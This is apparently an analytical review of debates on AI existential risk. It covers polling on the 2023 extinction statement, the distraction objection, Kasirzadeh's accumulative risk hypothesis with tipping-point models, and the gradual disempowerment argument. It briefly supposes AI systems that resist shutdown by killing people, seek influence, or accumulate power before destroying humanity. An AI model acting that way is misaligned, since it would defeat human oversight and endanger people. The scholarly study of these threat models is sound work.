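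The Harvard result is harder to dismiss. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give the number who answered as 273, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so these students really were less likely to agree than American adults had been a year earlier. Their age may be part of the reason. Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, although it expected a majority of even that group to support the statement. The students also differed from the public in education and probably in how much they used AI. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much the passing year contributed, if anything. Who is asked can easily matter more than when, since Kestin and Soares found 93 percent agreement among people waiting for a 2026 Harvard talk on AI extinction to begin.

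Respondents can also agree with the sentence without giving anything up. A review of US polls by AI Impacts found that most people agree with it but, when asked to compare AI with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, are more concerned about those. Fewer than 1 percent call AI the most important political issue. These results fit the weakest reading of "alongside", in which AI merely belongs on the list, and the complaint in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization.

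### The distraction objection

Many critics thought the statement would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing to people. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. In a tweet quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, the linguist Emily Bender compared the industry's warnings to shouting "Look a monster!" to distract from data theft, energy use and biased systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru also saw talk of extinction as a diversion. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.

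Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which topics get less attention as a result. Concern about extinction might draw attention away from biased hiring software, or from something unrelated to AI, such as pensions. It might also make people more suspicious of AI in general and so help the campaign against biased software.

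Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the objection as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians toward the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They found the causal claims unproven. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the concern about existential risk. They added that many of the statement's signatories were academics and others who did not share executives' interests. Uuk is not a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, but the evidence for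 the causal claims was indeed incomplete.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

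Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants in each experiment to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with their opening text, on a single topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison.

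Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be. If the distraction objection holds for individuals, people who had read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did.

The headlines did make AI seem more dangerous. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the February experiment and 0.25 in June. When the June participants used a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent level, 69 tests of effects that do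 not exist would produce three or four false positives on average.

The results for immediate harms were as follows. All figures are the difference between readers of the extinction headlines and the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
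| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance after the correction. The drop was not trivial, but it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and every participant rated all the statements rather than one from each category. In June, participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the two about equal in impact.

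This is decent evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. However, it covers only five headlines and the answers people gave straight afterwards, and months of news coverage might work differently. Participants can also rate both kinds of risk as serious, whereas a legislative committee with limited time has to choose between them. The experiments cannot test what happens to legislators' attention, funders' budgets or front-page space. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. Hoes put her conclusion more modestly than the title of the article when she said, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that talk of long-term risk was "not automatically" coming at the expense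 of present problems.

Institutions' actions in 2023 provide mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and in August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organization 1.33 million dollars over three years, more than it had ever given the organization before. But at the British government's AI summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to extinction. Existential risk got a small share of press coverage of AI risks in 27 countries, behind social and legal harms but ahead of environmental ones, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). We can't tell from this evidence what legislators, funders and editors would have done if nobody had published the statement.

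### How high the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price thought the critics were making a more basic mistake. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a disaster would cause a loss of $L$, has probability $p$, and costs $C$ to investigate, ignoring it makes sense only when $pL < C$, or $p < C/L$, a threshold that falls as $L$ grows.

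Price drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that people set the burden of proof according to which error is worse. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because sending a real case home could be fatal, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price argued that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk is so much worse than wrongly worrying about it that the burden falls on those who want to dismiss it. He accused *Nature*'s editors of dismissing "fearmongering narratives" without nearly enough expertise to be so sure, when leading AI scientists held the opposite view.

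Price's main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual rate at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggested starting with commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

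Taken literally, the principle requires much more than that. If a risk of one in 100,000 is tolerable for seven lives, the proportional risk for eight billion is about one in 100 trillion, and nobody can show that any new technology is that safe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger can demand your wallet by threatening a large enough disaster, however absurd the threat. Price replied that we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the estimates of experts who disagree.

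The best answer to Price came a year before his article, on the day the statement was released. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to making extinction risk a global priority, which requires urgency as well as importance, though they did not claim that the risk was zero. They argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once. Harms already under way deserved more weight if the signatories thought the danger was further off and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance.

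That dilemma is a little too simple, since a distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes decades. Their point about remedies is stronger. They thought that people using AI to gather wealth and power were a greater danger than a rogue machine, and that the rules AI executives were proposing would entrench those executives. Price's inequality covers the cost of investigating a risk, but a remedy can create risks of its own. If a licensing system lowers the chance of extinction by one in 1,000 but raises the chance of a permanent tyranny, which one judges equally bad, by the same amount, it has no net benefit, however large the stakes are.

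Price did not claim that his principle could rank remedies, and he wanted researchers to work on present and future risks together. Lazar and colleagues also wanted extreme risks to be discussed, as long as they did not dominate the discussion. Price's argument is a good reply to an editor who calls the whole subject fearmongering. It is much weaker support for the statement's claim that the risk of extinction from AI belongs among the world's top priorities. That claim depends on how soon the danger might arrive and what would reduce it, and the signatories had not agreed on either point.

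## The accumulative risk hypothesis and tipping points

Both sides of the distraction dispute mostly assumed that surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs are a different kind of problem from extinction. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University questioned that division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. She argued that these harms could build up into an existential catastrophe.

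### Two routes to the same outcome

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of existential risk from AI the decisive hypothesis. On this view, the risk is that "abrupt large-scale events" will cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her main example is Bostrom's superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to keep them from switching it off, or turn their bodies into more paperclips.

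Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience (its ability to absorb a shock and recover) "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor, and to the nuclear arms race, in which each new weapon adds a little to the danger.

The two hypotheses lead to equally bad outcomes and differ only in how those outcomes come about. The accumulative hypothesis requires a collapse, whereas under the gradual disempowerment argument of 2025, people could lose their influence while society keeps functioning.

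### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each user, and convincing forgeries are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hijack networked refrigerators and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories design deadlier pathogens with AI. Democracies and dictatorships both watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

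In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and the crash sets off riots. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose small errors were tolerable in normal times, start to fail badly as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that irreversible collapse becomes a real possibility.

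In this story the earlier harms matter mainly because they make the blackouts harder to recover from. A country with stable markets and a public that trusted its officials might get through the same week with far less damage.

### What the systems analysis adds

Kasirzadeh compares the two hypotheses using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She traces how a disturbance starts, spreads through the system's connections, and grows through feedback until the whole system changes state. In one example of feedback, a government increases surveillance, its citizens resist, and it responds with more surveillance.

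In the decisive case, the damage comes from a single superintelligence connected to nearly every part of society. Whatever computing power it acquires helps it acquire more, and nothing slows it down. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb only some parts of society. The damage spreads along narrower paths, but different kinds of damage worsen one another, and society gradually becomes less able to correct itself.

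She concludes that decisive risks need central control, on the model of nuclear nonproliferation, while accumulative risks need many bodies that each monitor a sector and share what they find. The second approach resembles how financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system.

The account so far is qualitative. Kasirzadeh mentions the mathematics of sudden transitions but sets it aside as too technical for her paper. The simplest version of the mathematics is short, however, and makes the idea of lost resilience much more precise.

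### A slow push and a sudden jump

The textbook equation for a tipping point is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a + x - x^3$$

Here $x$ is the state of a system and $a$ is the outside pressure on it. The right-hand side is the rate at which $x$ changes, so the system is at rest when that rate is zero. In *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks*, Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues (2019) use a more general form of this equation as a minimal model of ecosystems and ice sheets.

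With no pressure ($a = 0$), the system has three resting points, at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The middle one is unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop, and the other two are stable. Suppose $-1$ is the healthy state and the pressure slowly rises. The table gives the healthy resting point, the size of the sudden shock needed to push $x$ past the unstable point, and the time a small disturbance takes to fade, relative to the time under no pressure.

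| Pressure $a$ | Healthy resting point | Shock needed to tip the system | Relative recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 10.5 |

At $a = \sqrt{4/27}$, or about 0.385, the healthy resting point meets the unstable one and both vanish, so $x$ jumps to about 1.15. Lowering the pressure slightly does not bring it back. Even at $a = 0$, $x$ only falls to 1, and the pressure has to drop below $-0.385$ before $x$ returns to the lower state. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

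Kasirzadeh's hypothesis fits the third column well if $a$ represents the accumulated harms and the shock represents her trigger. A shock of 0.2 does no lasting damage when $a$ is 0.3, but it tips the system when $a$ is 0.38. Someone watching only the state of the system would have seen little change as $a$ rose from 0.3 to 0.38.

The equation illustrates a possibility but is not evidence about AI. Nobody knows what $x$ would be for a whole society, and the jump comes from the cubic term, which mathematicians include to produce it. If the equation were $dx/dt = a - x$, the resting point would be $x = a$. Doubling the pressure would then double the damage, and removing the pressure would undo all of it. Anyone who applies the first equation to society needs a reason to think it fits better than the second.

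### Warning signs and false alarms

The last column of the table suggests a way to anticipate a tipping point. Near one, the system recovers more slowly from small shocks, an effect called critical slowing down. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this and related warning signs in *Nature* in 2009. As *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* explains, observers can look for slowing down without disturbing the system, because it should also appear in natural fluctuations. These become larger, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. In a lake, for example, phosphorus levels should vary more before the water shifts to a nutrient-rich state.

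Scheffer's review prompted a lot of research. According to *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, most of the papers published between 2014 and 2017 found signals before abrupt changes. But a signal is useful for prediction only if it is mostly absent when no collapse is coming.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten honeybee colonies in Italy. Five had a mite infestation and collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Proverbio and colleagues scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 perfect. Rising variance scored 0.53, and growing similarity between successive measurements scored 0.38, worse than guessing. A simple fall in average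 temperature scored highest, at 0.66.

Ten hives is a very small sample, but simulations gave a similar result. A model colony slowed down as it approached a tipping point, but the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data. Proverbio and colleagues also suggest that mortality in a real hive may change too fast for the theory, which assumes slowly rising pressure.

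Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo an abrupt transition. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the reverse error is also possible, because a system can approach a tipping point while the quantity being measured looks stable. The signals performed somewhat better in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students' mathematics practice. About 78 percent of the students with early signals later moved to a markedly different level of performance, so many apparent false alarms had preceded a real change, even when the student did not drop out.

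The rarer collapses are, the larger the share of warning signals that are false. Suppose a signal appears before 80 percent of collapses and in 20 percent of periods when no collapse is coming. If one period in 100 precedes a collapse, the chance that a signal is correct is $0.008/(0.008 + 0.198)$, or about 4 percent.

Kasirzadeh wants monitoring systems that would detect when accumulating harms approach a dangerous level. The bee experiment is discouraging because a hive should be easier to monitor than a society. Beekeepers know what a collapsed hive looks like and can measure its temperature. Measuring recovery directly may be more practical, for instance by recording how long hospitals and banks take to resume work after an outage. Even a reliable measure of fragility would not predict when the next cyberattack will come.

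### Whether the harms would interact

The hypothesis depends on the harms worsening one another. Krönke and colleagues found that the strength of such links strongly affects how far tipping spreads. They simulated networks of 100 elements, each with its own tipping point, pushed one element past that point and counted how many others followed. None did when the links were weak (below about 0.1 in their units), and nearly all did when the links were strong. At intermediate strengths, a cascade usually either stopped almost at once or spread through almost the entire network.

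Five harms with weak links between them would therefore remain five separate problems. Kasirzadeh cites research on some kinds of cascade, such as trading errors that spread through financial markets, but she does not measure the links among her five harms. She makes them interact in her scenario and leaves simulations to future work. So the paper shows that the harms might interact but gives little indication of how likely that is. She also writes that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the hypothesis out of hand, but it isn't a reason to believe it.

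Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to resist, as the Luddites did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. His objection is a little too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries, and she describes society's capacity for self-correction as declining, which implies that society can correct itself at first. But she doesn't explain why self-correction should eventually fail.

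Resistance might not help much either. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking had little lasting effect, and he thinks conflict between people who depend on AI and people it has pushed aside could itself become a major disruption. In the equation, protest could either lower $a$ or be the shock.

### The frog

Kasirzadeh describes her hypothesis as a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story that a frog will jump out of hot water but stay in slowly heated water until it dies. In fact, a healthy frog will get out when the water becomes uncomfortable, if it can. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tried to escape slowly heated water, but a frog whose brain he had removed sat still.

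The mistake matters because Jedlička and Kasirzadeh disagree about whether people would notice and react. The image works only if something has already damaged society's ability to notice danger or act on it. Kasirzadeh suggests manipulated information and the loss of trust in institutions as possible causes. The claim that they would do such damage is substantial and needs its own evidence, but the fable makes it sound like a fact of nature. The fable also has no trigger, since the frog dies of steadily rising heat. A closer comparison would be a bridge that rusts for years until an ordinary truck brings it down.

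There are better reasons to think that people could overlook slow harm. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and acceptable, but together they make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Even someone who noticed that the user had become isolated couldn't easily tell whether the assistant had caused the isolation or the user had turned to it out of loneliness. The difficulty of detecting such harm is a reason to look harder for it, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists.

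### Whether the trigger is decisive after all

A skeptic could call the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario decisive, since it is itself an abrupt, large-scale event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies such collapses as decisive because they have a clear trigger, even though the vulnerability builds up beforehand.

One way to settle this is to ask whether society would have recovered from the same shock without the build-up. If so, the accumulated harms made the difference, and the label "accumulative" is useful. Her scenario does poorly on this test. She writes in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but an attack that blacks out parts of three continents is not modest and might devastate a healthy one. A story in which an ordinary regional blackout led to ruin would have illustrated the hypothesis much better.

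Christiano's "bang" also combines a slow build-up with a sudden trigger, but it requires AI systems that seek influence, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require any system to have goals of its own.

It is harder to show that a catastrophe would be permanent than to show that it could be triggered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the probability of an existential outcome through catastrophe as $p(1 - Q)$, where $p$ is the chance of the catastrophe and $Q$ is the chance of recovering from it. If $p$ is 20 percent and $Q$ is 95 percent, the existential risk is only 1 percent.

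Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid showed how quickly a local crisis becomes a global one. This explains how a collapse could reach every country and leave none able to help the others, but not why the survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries. Most economies recovered from Covid within a few years. Hysteresis doesn't explain a permanent collapse either, since a system that has tipped can still return if pushed hard enough in the other direction. A worldwide blackout would also switch off most of the AI systems that had been causing the harm.

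Several findings would count against the hypothesis. Hospitals, banks and power grids might adopt AI for a decade and still recover from failures as quickly as before. The harms might stay within the sectors where they began. Simulations that included protest, regulation and repair might produce collapse only when the links between harms were much stronger than any researchers had measured. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction by arguing that the complexity makes it more realistic. That may be true, but the complexity also makes the hypothesis easier to reconcile with any course of events, because a defender can always say that fragility was building up during a calm decade.

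### Survival stories

The distinction affects attempts to calculate p(doom). *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen. In a "technical plateau", scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building such systems. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans them. Under "alignment", powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under "oversight", people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

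They treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent doom. The probability of doom, or p(doom), is then the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances were one half, p(doom) would be $0.5^4$, or about 6 percent.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used Kasirzadeh's distinction to question this model in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). If risk can accumulate, she argued, a technical plateau does not guarantee survival. Even if AI never becomes much more powerful than it is now, it might still weaken institutions as it spreads through them.

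Vredenburgh also doubted that accidents would frighten people into a ban, the route to a cultural plateau that Cappelen and colleagues thought most promising. Her example is a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves over decades, but one that ran short could still borrow from the others, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules. The system coped with shocks until its reserves had fallen too far. Small accidents may therefore fail to warn people in time. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now use to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Her example is a good model of hidden fragility, but the world recovered from the crisis, as it did from Covid.

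Her other worry is about the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that one should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. If each new use of AI adds a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, a regulator who judges them one at a time will approve every one, but 10,000 of them together carry a risk of $1 - 0.99999^{10000}$, or about 9.5 percent. The principle leaves open whether it applies to each decision or to the whole set.

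In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues argued that their model can include both kinds of risk. They define a technical plateau over thousands of years, so it would not count as a plateau if weak AI slowly destroyed humanity over centuries. This meets the objection but makes the model's first layer much harder to assess, because one must now predict that AI progress will stall and also show that the AI people already have is safe to live with for thousands of years. They also pointed out that either a gradual or a sudden route can lead to either a gradual or a sudden outcome. For example, AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

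On precaution, they replied that each year of AI development makes another year of development more likely, and that a decision-maker should count this effect too. The total risk would eventually cross whatever threshold the precautionary principle sets. They agreed with Vredenburgh that politicians would find it hard to act on this.

### Common ground with the critics of extinction talk

Kasirzadeh's broadest claim is that the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about present harms. She illustrates the split with a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". If harms such as surveillance and manipulation can weaken society until it collapses, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on them too.

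This agreement is real but limited. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social harms have existential implications. A biased hiring program wrongs the people it rejects whether or not it weakens civilization, and campaigners against it may not welcome an argument that makes its importance depend on a future collapse. Someone focused on extinction would still prioritize the harms that most damage resilience, perhaps insecure power grids, and might rank biased hiring well below them.

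The remedies can also conflict. Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with separate monitoring of each sector. But international monitoring of AI development could give governments new powers to watch companies and citizens, and surveillance is one of the harms that lead to society's collapse in her scenario.

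## The gradual disempowerment argument of 2025

Kasirzadeh's accumulative route ends in an unmistakable collapse. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued that people could lose control of their future without any collapse, and called this gradual disempowerment. Later that year they presented the argument at a leading machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Krueger had also initiated the 2023 extinction statement, which does not mention disempowerment.

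In this account, AI systems do what companies and governments ask, while most people slowly lose their say over what those companies and governments do. This can happen without the AI systems deceiving anyone or seeking power.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument has five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests, partly because they cannot work without human labor, thought and consent.
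2. AI will become able to do nearly all of that work, often better and more cheaply.
3. Companies and countries that replace people with AI will outcompete those that hold back.
4. Once institutions no longer depend on people, votes and consumer choices will carry less weight too, because people will have little left to withhold.
5. Losing influence in one area will make people lose it faster in the others.

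If all five are true, people could lose their influence permanently. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is also possible, because human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and institutions that didn't depend on people might use those resources for other things.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, defended it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed free and educated people to make them richer and stronger.

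Pensioners are an awkward case for this view. They no longer work, yet governments spend heavily on them, presumably because they vote and have working relatives who care about them. This doesn't refute the premise, which includes the word "partly", but it is hard to tell how large that part is because industrial work and mass voting spread through many of the same countries at about the same time.

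### The economy, culture and the state

Economists often object that people will always find some work, since even a far better producer can gain by leaving some tasks to others. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he argues that employing someone also takes time and trust, which is why companies would not want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. Once machines are more reliable than people, he expects a hospital that lets a human operate to look reckless. People who lose their wages and have no other income also lose their influence as customers.

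Culture is the least familiar part of the argument, and Duvenaud credits it mainly to Kulveit. Customs and beliefs spread from person to person, and in the past groups with very harmful customs or beliefs tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. Wealth has already weakened this check. AI could weaken it further by producing much of what people read and watch, by talking with them for hours a day, and eventually by exchanging ideas with other AI systems. A belief that harmed humans could then thrive as long as it spread well.

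Governments have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Duvenaud expects that for people living on a state income, the main way left to get richer would be to campaign for a larger payment. Politics would become less stable, and governments that quietly limited their citizens' power would have an advantage over those that didn't.

These changes could speed one another up. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and media. A government that uses AI to shape opinion can make it harder for citizens to organize against those companies. If people come to believe that handing decisions to machines is sensible and modern, they will vote for it and buy from firms that do it.

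Tom Davidson asked why the same links wouldn't keep things good, since things start out good. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the argument, he suspected that the other two losses depended on people losing economic power first. One of the paper's authors replied that enthusiasm for handing over power could spread by itself, and Davidson agreed that ordinary competition might drive it. The links clearly exist, but nobody has shown whether they would keep things good or make them worse.

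### A treasury that no longer depends on wages

Kulveit and colleagues warn that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to make sure their citizens are represented. Suppose, for example, that a country taxes all income at 30 percent, and over some decades AI triples its economy while total wages fall by three-quarters. The state's tax revenue would triple, even though it would collect only a quarter as much from wages as before.

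| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Company profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Wage-tax revenue lost if half of all workers strike for a year, as a share of total revenue | 30% | 2.5% |
| Treasury's net gain from a training program that costs 10 and raises wages by a tenth | +8 | −5.5 |

People have lost 450 in wages, but the government collects 600 more in tax. It can replace every lost wage and have 150 left over, so everyone could be better off. Yet a strike that would once have badly damaged the budget now does it little harm, and educating workers now costs the treasury more than it brings in. If three AI companies pay nearly all the tax on profits, each can threaten almost a third of the government's revenue by leaving. Citizens still receive the money, but only because the government chooses to pay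 it.

The closest real examples of a state that hardly needs its people are what political scientists call rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and often give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs them.

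### A catastrophe without a date

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a weakened society or a shock. AI might run the power grid and hospitals so well that the grid is more reliable than ever and hospitals recover from failures in minutes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups gradual disempowerment with accumulative risk and defines both by a critical event that triggers catastrophe. But it then describes a pathway with no critical event, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can no longer afford to live.

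Each step toward disempowerment can look like an improvement. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how the process might go. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, who copy it. Later a corporate board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. By the time officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them, the first adopters have had years of success.

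This makes it hard to say when the catastrophe happened. If the share of revenue from wages in the example fell from 60 to 5 percent over 40 years, it would drop by about 1.4 percentage points a year, and no year would stand out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The second condition might become true in a particular year, but people would find out only by trying to take back control and failing, perhaps decades later.

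Duvenaud thinks the process will most likely start slowly, with people's ties to the state weakening until much of the military is automated, and then give way to something faster, such as a coup. Historians could date the coup, but the earlier losses would have made it possible. He and his coauthors wanted to show that people could end up in much the same position even without a coup.

All this makes gradual disempowerment hard to warn about. Nobody wants a pandemic, but here the hazard is capable AI itself, which, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes, is largely desirable. Figures such as rising output and falling working hours would also appear if things were going well. A person who earns more than her parents did, and whose government runs smoothly, may reasonably ask what the harm is. Job losses are the part people already worry about,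 but a generous state income could calm that worry without restoring anyone's influence.

Like Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the warning is hard to refute. It would be more useful if it included something people could check, such as whether a benefits agency still has enough trained staff to run for a week without its AI systems.

Jedlička doubts that the drift would go unnoticed. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues treat people as if they would watch AI spread without interpreting it or organizing against it. People's expectations can matter as much as the facts, as when a false rumor brings down a sound bank because enough customers believe it. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect advanced AI. A warning that convinces people could then provoke the conflict that the gradual account leaves out. This is a good reason not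 to treat the drift as inevitable, though resistance is hard to organize while most people are getting richer.

### Whether good advice would prevent it

Davidson argues that if AI is aligned, presidents and company heads will be able to ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where events are leading, and will learn that they are about to lose power. He thinks only a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them reach agreements.

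Duvenaud calls good advice the biggest reason for hope. But he says people can see a disaster coming, such as a world war, and still fail to coordinate against it. He also expects governments to keep fully capable assistants for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions" that won't help organize a really effective protest. A co-author adds that cooperation creates gains to bargain over, often with no obviously fair way to split them.

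Davidson's argument is strongest for people in power, who can get honest advice and act on it. It is much weaker for ordinary citizens, who might understand exactly what was happening but have no way to stop it.

### Legal ownership and real power

People could lose their wages without losing their wealth. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever remained. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, makes a similar argument about politics, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute the gains to workers who lose their jobs.

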